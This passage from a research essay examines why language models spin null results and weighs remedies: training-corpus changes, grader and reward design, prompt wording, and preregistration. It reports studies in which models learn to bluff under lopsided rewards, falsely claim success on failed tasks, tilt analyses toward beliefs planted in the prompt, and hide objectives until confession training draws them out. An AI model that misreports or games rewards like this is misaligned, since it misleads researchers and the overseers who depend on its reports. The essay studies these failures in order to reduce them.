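$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} .$$

The value 1.96 sets a two-sided false-positive rate of 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing a spin rate of 60% from one of 45% takes about 170 reports per group. A design with two checkpoints, two genres and two levels of clarity has eight groups, so it needs about 1,360 reports. Distinguishing 60% from 55% would take about 1,530 reports per group.

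Some predictions compare two differences, for example whether genre matters less after post-training. Detecting a 15-point change in the effect of genre would take about 340 reports in each of the four groups. Each report in a group should come from a different table. If one table tends to produce spin, twenty reports on it provide much less information than one report on each of twenty tables.

Unreadable reports could undermine the comparison, as they did in *OptimismBench*. If 40% of the base model's reports are unreadable and 60% of the rest contain spin, the true rate of spin could be anywhere from 36% to 76%, depending on how many of the unreadable reports would have contained it. A few worked examples in the prompt would help a base model write complete abstracts, but they would also show it how to frame results. The examples should therefore describe methods only, or include plain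 and spun conclusions in equal numbers.

A small open model may not have the habit of positive framing at all. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a turn of phrase that commercial models overuse in Mandarin. They used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human writing, but ten of twelve open base and post-trained checkpoints used it less than 0.5 times. If Olmo 3 wrote up nearly every null result plainly at every stage, the experiment would show little about why a commercial model does not. The experimenter could check for this with a trial run on a few dozen tables before paying for any training.

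## Which remedies follow from each explanation

Corpus remedies change the text models are trained on, and reward remedies change how developers score reports or what users ask for. A third group of measures limits which claims can appear in a report and would help under either explanation.

### Changing what models read

Publication bias could affect a model's framing through spin in published null papers, a shortage of null papers, missing or unclear results, or genre habits. Each corpus remedy would deal with only some of these:

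| Remedy | What it could correct | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Archives of null results | Shortage of null papers, unclear results | Genre habits, because database records don't read like abstracts |
| More weight on registered reports | Shortage of null papers, unclear results, some genre habits | Spin in ordinary articles |
| Removing spun papers | Spin | The shortage of null papers, which would get worse |
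| Labelling documents by reporting quality and asking for the good label | Spin, genre habits | Unclear results |
| Null papers in the context | Shortage of null papers, unclear results | Spin, if the chosen papers contain it |

An archive could hold null results that researchers never wrote up. The review *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* suggests that electronic lab notebooks could make failed reactions easier to share, because they store all the data systematically. Training on such records would bring a model's predicted failure rate closer to the true one. It would do less to change how the model writes about results, because a database record does not show how to word the abstract of a failed experiment.

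Lee warns that a large number of careless failure reports could be worse than the current lack of reports, and considers a flawed method worth documenting only if the mistake is common enough that a warning would help others. A model trained on many reports of experiments that failed because of bugs in the code could learn that sound methods do not work, which would replace false successes with false null results.

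Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that AI conferences should encourage negative results, for example by funding workshops for them, but they do not test this proposal. They also count 818,642 papers in information and computer science in 2024, 72% more than in 2019. A few thousand null reports would hardly change the overall share of null results, but they could give a model enough examples in a narrow field.

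Developers could also repeat registered reports in the training text. Suppose a field has 1,000 ordinary papers, of which 96% are positive, and 71 registered reports, of which 44% are positive. Showing a model each registered report ten times would lower the share of positive papers from about 93% to 74%. If the model used that share as its prior, and an unclear log was 50 times as likely under a null result as under a positive one, the chance of positive framing would fall from about 20% to 5.5%. However, the model might learn to write plainly only when asked for a registered report.

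Removing spun papers works only as well as the filter that identifies them. In the earlier example, 20 of the 25 null papers that journals published, or 80%, contained spin. A filter that was right 97% of the time, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was on the cancer abstracts, would reduce this share to about 11%. One that was right 67% of the time, the average for the 22 models in that test, would reduce it only to 66%. Both filters would discard more than half of the null papers.

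Labeling spun papers instead of filtering them out avoids losing the facts they contain. A developer could put a marker such as "plain reporting" or "spun reporting" at the start of each training document and ask the trained model for plain reporting. The model could then learn those facts without treating the spin as an example to follow. Wrong labels would cause the same errors as a filter that misclassifies papers.

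An experiment with a simpler habit suggests that markers can work. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained models on examples that sometimes contained the phrase "Thanks for the question", with no rule about when to use it. After further training, how often the models used the phrase varied from 0% to 90% across repeated runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, all 20 runs followed the rule halfway through training and 19 still did at the end. Reporting quality is harder to label than a fixed phrase, because whether a sentence is plain reporting or spin depends on the results it describes.

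Adding papers that report null results to a model's context requires no new training. Lee has proposed a forecasting experiment in which the prompts would contain 10 to 200 records of failures. Lee expects the best forecasts when the prompt also includes successes and explains each failure. The experiment has no results yet, and it would not test how models write up results.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents analyse the same stock-market data. After the agents read the five top-rated reports, their estimates became much more alike, largely because the agents imitated the reports. An agent given five honest null reports as examples in its context might write more plainly, but it might also copy their conclusion when its own data show an effect.

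### What failed reactions taught a chemistry model

Lee cites a chemistry experiment as early evidence that failure data help models. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, started with a model that predicts the product of a chemical reaction. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a form of reinforcement learning that made use of 748 failed reactions. The table shows the share of successful reactions that each version predicted correctly:

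| Successful reactions in training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.91% | 58.55% |
| 220 | 68.48% | 63.15% |

With only 22 successes, ordinary fine-tuning did not improve on the starting model, while reinforcement learning gained about 3.6 percentage points. With 220 successes, ordinary fine-tuning was better. The failures therefore helped when successes were scarce, but in the published literature it is failures that are scarce. On a second dataset, from real laboratory screening, reinforcement learning raised test accuracy from 42.7% to 44.1% when successes were scarce.

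Toniato and colleagues used the failures to train a classifier that separates successful from failed reactions, and rewarded the model according to the classifier's output, rather than giving the model the failures as text to imitate. The experiment shows that failures contain information that can improve predictions. It does not test whether a model reports failures candidly, because this model predicts reaction products and does not describe how experiments went.

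### Chauhan's three proposals

Chauhan makes three proposals for research systems that learn from the literature. The first is to create machine-readable databases of null results. Each record would give the hypothesis, protocol, outcome, effect size, confidence interval, preregistration link and origin of the data. The confidence interval is especially useful because it lets an agent tell a study that ruled out an important effect from one too small to do so.

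Such databases would mainly help agents that search the literature. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves a person with less of it. An agent that found only the early papers could propose new treatments based on the theory, although a large replication across many laboratories found little support for it. Even a complete database would not be enough if the search missed the null records in it. Chauhan points out that a query built around a hypothesis often resembles supporting abstracts more closely than null records, which may describe the failure in different words.

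The second proposal is to score systems on how they use retracted papers:

$$R_a = 1-\frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\max(1,\ \text{citations that support a claim})}.$$

A report with 40 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, would score 0.95. Chauhan expects many systems to score about 0.998 on ordinary topics because retractions are so rare, which makes the score informative mainly on topics where many papers are doubtful. Language models can fail to flag such papers. In one study Chauhan cites, ChatGPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers and never mentioned the retractions or concerns. But the score would do little to reduce positive-result framing, because an agent could cite only sound papers and still spin its own null result.

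The third proposal is a "training corpus card" that would accompany AI-generated research. It would list the system's sources and knowledge cutoff, whether the developers had filtered out retracted papers, and the share of indexed claims that were null, failed, contradicted or not replicated. In Chauhan's invented example, a chemistry system, that share is 8%, and the system keeps its own reports out of later searches until a person has checked them. This rule would slow the feedback loop in which models learn from papers that models wrote.

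A card would let researchers compare systems trained on different literatures, which they cannot do now, but it would not by itself change a model's framing. The proposed card counts null results without recording how many of them contain spin, so it would miss the most direct way a model could learn spin. Chauhan has not tested any of the three proposals.

### Changing what earns the reward

A grader that compares each claim with the data can remove the incentive for spin, as the earlier calculation with a 17% detection rate showed. But while a program can check a claim such as "the interval includes zero" against a results table, it can't check one such as "this confirms the promise of the approach".

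Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards with this imbalance. In one task, a model must decide whether code is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input that makes the code fail, and a program can check this. No test can prove that code is correct, so the model gets the reward whenever it answers "correct", even when the code has a bug.

Suppose that "correct" always earns b, while "buggy" earns r if the model's example works, which happens with probability p. On code with a bug, the honest answer earns pr on average, so it pays better than the bluff when

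$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1 .$$

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this condition in seven settings with small models, including two code models, logic puzzles and school mathematics. The model ended up bluffing nearly all the time in most runs with a ratio well below 1, but in no run with a ratio above 1. Some runs just below 1 recovered because the models got better at producing valid examples before they stopped trying.

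In research reports, giving a sound null result the same reward as a success still favours spin if the grader checks null results more strictly. If the grader accepts 70% of plain null reports and never questions a vague claim of success, an accepted null report would need about 1.43 times the reward of a success for the two to match on average. Equal rewards work better when the grader checks both kinds of claim. In the logic puzzles, the models stayed at least 90% honest when every answer needed a valid proof.

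Rewarding null results more heavily can also go wrong. With a reward ratio of 2, the code models still recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs after 100 training steps, about the same as before training. With a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%, and called the rest buggy or gave no usable answer. A developer who rewarded null results too heavily could likewise end up with a model that dismisses real effects.

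Bottman and Oblomkov reduced the long-run reward needed for honest answers by starting with a generous reward and then cutting it. On the harder logic puzzles, the model stayed at least 67% honest after the cut. When the same model was trained with the lower reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. Even models that had learned to bluff on the easier puzzles still represented the right answer internally, so changing the reward later may restore honest reports.

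Graders can also pass a report because nothing in it is wrong. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about a research question and asked them to analyse the same data rigorously. The agents' conclusions matched their beliefs. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 analyses, and at least two of three human experts approved 31 of the 40 they checked. The reviewers saw a summary of each final analysis, with about as much detail as a published paper would give. A grader therefore needs the log as well as the report to detect this kind of selection.

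Developers would avoid some of these problems by grading the agent's plan before the results exist, as journals do for registered reports. The score would be the same whether the experiment succeeded or failed, so the agent would gain nothing by searching for a better result or spinning the one it had. But if developers score only the plan, no reward depends on the write-up, and the agent's framing could drift.

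### Training models to admit failure

Feng and colleagues measured that kind of drift. Their models had to combine four numbers to reach a target, and the reward depended only on solving the puzzle. The starting model had already learned to report when its answer was wrong. The models from 20 training runs, which differed only in their random choices, solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles but reported 26% to 90% of their failures.

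On average, the models admitted 63% of their failures, compared with 68% for the starting model. Ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below. A reward that ignores candour can therefore leave it to chance rather than reduce it. A developer who finds one model candid can't assume that the next model trained with the same recipe will be. Smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show such a wide spread.

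Feng and colleagues reduced the spread in admission rates by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. In 19 pairs of runs with a larger model, this penalty cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 28 to 9 percentage points. The share of failures in which the model falsely claimed success fell from 27% to 14%, and the share it did not mention fell from 21% to 2%. The penalty also made smaller models solve fewer puzzles.

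This approach preserves the model's existing habit. It suits a model that already reports null results candidly, but a model that learned from the literature to spin them would keep doing so. The approach therefore works better alongside a corpus remedy than in place of one.

Developers can also reward admissions directly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes 2025 work in which OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after each answer. The reward for an honest confession did not depend on how well the model had done the task, and the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. In another 2025 method, self-report fine-tuning, researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models also became more willing to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

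These results are encouraging because an agent that has spun a null result often has the information needed to admit it. But a confession helps only if the reader sees it. An agent could write "outperforms a strong baseline" in the abstract and admit in a separate file that the confidence interval included zero. *Split Personality Training* separates the confession from the main answer even further, by putting the honest persona in a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. The honesty training therefore can neither harm nor improve that answer.

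A direct reward also has to come while the model still sometimes writes plain null reports, because it can only reinforce answers that the model produces during training. Feng and colleagues found that such a reward could increase admissions that a model still made occasionally, but could not bring back admissions that had disappeared from its sampled answers.

### Changing the request

Users can remove some of the pressure toward positive results without retraining the model. An explicit request for supporting results can change an agent's conclusion, as Claude Code's verdicts on the immigration question showed. A user who wants an honest answer should ask whether the method works rather than ask for evidence that it does.

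The request should also leave out what the team believes. Miao and colleagues gave agents a short paragraph stating a belief, with an otherwise neutral instruction to use their best statistical judgment. On the immigration question, agents given opposing beliefs reported effects that differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the difference between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller difference remained even when the researchers shuffled the data so that it contained no effect. The later repetition of this experiment suggested that the problem may be smaller in newer models.

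A more exact standard for claiming success reduces false positives but can also lead agents to miss real effects. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents had to decide whether a model could forecast simulated financial returns better than the historical average. All four agents claimed success too often when there was nothing to predict. Adding one sentence that set a 5% significance level reduced the false positives of the three commercial agents, but they also detected fewer real effects.

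General instructions to be cautious may also lead the agent to hedge everything. Suppose an agent adds the same warning to 95% of its false findings and 85% of its true ones. The warning should then raise a reader's odds that a finding is false by only 12%, and readers will soon learn to skip it. A useful caveat has to depend on the result, for example by giving the interval or the number of analyses the agent ran.

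### Measures that help whatever the cause

Fixing a primary outcome and a rule for interpreting it before the analysis leaves an agent less room for spin. In the image-sorting example, the rule could be to claim an improvement only if the whole 95% interval lies above zero. A results template would then require the outcome, the estimate, the interval, the number of runs and the conclusion that follows from the rule.

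A program should fill in the conclusion by applying a rule written in advance. The agent that tested embeddings had written a sensible rule but left it out of its abstract. A template that applied the rule automatically would have prevented this. Review can also help, as it did in that case. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* reports that the agents in the series adopted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings in full and the other 11 in part.

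*CONFIRM* (2026) tests a stricter version of the idea in brain imaging. A language model writes the analysis plan, ordinary code carries it out, and five fixed checks determine whether the system may report the finding. On cases designed to contain no valid finding, the system supported at most 3% of claims, compared with 23% to 38% for the alternatives. Language models acting as judges endorsed findings distorted by differences between scanning sites, even when the distortion was visible to them.

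The checks withhold some claims that do replicate. CONFIRM supported no more than 61% of claims that the existing literature supports. Some of the claims it did not support were probably wrong, since 87% of those withheld by its strictest version also failed to replicate in an independent group of people, but the other 13% did replicate. A withheld claim should therefore be reported as "not established", because "no effect" would create a false null result.

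Fixing only the quantity to be estimated is too weak a remedy. When Miao and colleagues did this, agents with opposing beliefs still reached different conclusions, because they could choose the sample, the control variables and the statistical model. These choices accumulated over ten rounds of analysis. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round and then moved apart.

A log of every run makes such choices visible. Miao and colleagues use logs to calculate an m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have chosen for the same data. For a reported result t₀,

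$$m(t_0) = 2\min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\},$$

where T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those that passed review. If 20 of 1,000 acceptable analyses gave a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value would be 0.04. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and imagines new data, whereas an m-value keeps the data fixed and imagines other analyses.

The researchers collected 4,392 acceptable analyses of the immigration question for about $100. Of the results that human teams had reported as statistically significant, 40% had an m-value below 0.05. One had a z-score of −12.2, which is very strong evidence by the usual standard, but an m-value of only 0.03. A low m-value does not prove that an analysis is wrong, because an unusual analysis can be the best one. The value also depends on which agents and prompts generated the comparison set. A low m-value is therefore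 a better reason to ask for an explanation than to reject a paper.

Repeated analyses can also show how much a conclusion depends on one choice. In Gao and Xiao's experiment with 150 agents, written reviews by other AI models left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. Gao and Xiao therefore had one agent list the possible choices, a second judge which were valid, a third run all the valid combinations and a fourth check the work. The second agent judged the choices before any estimates existed, so it could not favour those that gave a good result.

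They applied this procedure to ten published papers, for tens of dollars each. In two, the main conclusion did not hold in any valid combination. Five contained a claim of robustness that the paper's own data did not support. Humans wrote these papers, but the same procedure would work on an agent's report. The replay correction described earlier does a similar job for a single agent's p-value.

Preregistration is harder to enforce for agents than for people. A human researcher can register a plan before collecting data, but an agent may already have the data and can test hundreds of analyses in an hour. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, found a way around this for studies that use a language model to label data:

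1. The researchers settle their prompts and settings on existing models.
2. They register the full procedure, along with the kinds of future model that will qualify.
3. They wait for the first qualifying model to come out.
4. They run the registered procedure on that model and report the result.

Researchers cannot adjust a prompt to suit a model that does not exist yet. Thomas and colleagues tested the method with 20 models and 11 ways of prompting them, on two tasks with no real effect. In one, the models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. In the other, they judged which of two days' food diaries contained fewer calories. When a prompt produced a false finding with one model, the same prompt did not produce one with the next model in 17 of 23 cases (74%) in the first task and 32 of 44 (73%) in the second.

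Chance may explain much of the second figure. The researchers counted a false finding when a model chose the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model that guessed at random would do that about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such findings would disappear in another round of random guesses. The protection is still useful, because a fresh test is meant to remove chance findings. Thomas and colleagues also found that real effects were about as likely to reappear with the next model as with the same one. The median wait for a new model would have been 10.3 days.

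Preregistration does not control how an agent describes the result, but the registration form asks for the exact tests and how the researchers will interpret them. Those answers could supply the rule for a results template. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams note that AI conferences do not require preregistration. They also cite evidence that it can make projects longer and more stressful for people, although researchers who have used it generally recommend it.

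### Comparing the remedies

The log-odds formula shows how the corpus and reward remedies would combine. In the earlier example, a model starts with a 60% chance of positive framing, and a reward tilt of 2 raises it to 92%. If a corpus remedy halved the starting chance to 30%, the same tilt would raise it to about 76%. Removing only the tilt would leave the chance at 60%, and applying both remedies would lower it to 30%.

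The ranking changes with the inputs:

| Starting chance | Reward tilt | No remedy | Starting chance halved | Tilt removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 92% | 76% | 60% | 30% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 71% | 41% | 60% | 30% |
| 90% | 2 | 98.5% | 86% | 90% | 45% |
| 20% | 3 | 83% | 69% | 20% | 10% |

Halving a starting chance of p₀ lowers the log-odds by

$$\ln\frac{2-p_0}{1-p_0} .$$

Removing the tilt is the better choice when the tilt exceeds a threshold, which is about 0.8 for a starting chance of 20%, 1.25 for 60% and 2.4 for 90%. Corpus remedies therefore work better than reward remedies when the model learned a strong tilt from the literature, and worse when it learned a mild one.

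A developer can also go beyond removing the bias toward positive framing by rewarding plain reports. This would reduce the chance of positive framing below its starting level, even without changes to the training corpus. But the developer would need a grader that can distinguish plain reports from spun ones, and rewarding null results too heavily would risk making the model report false ones.
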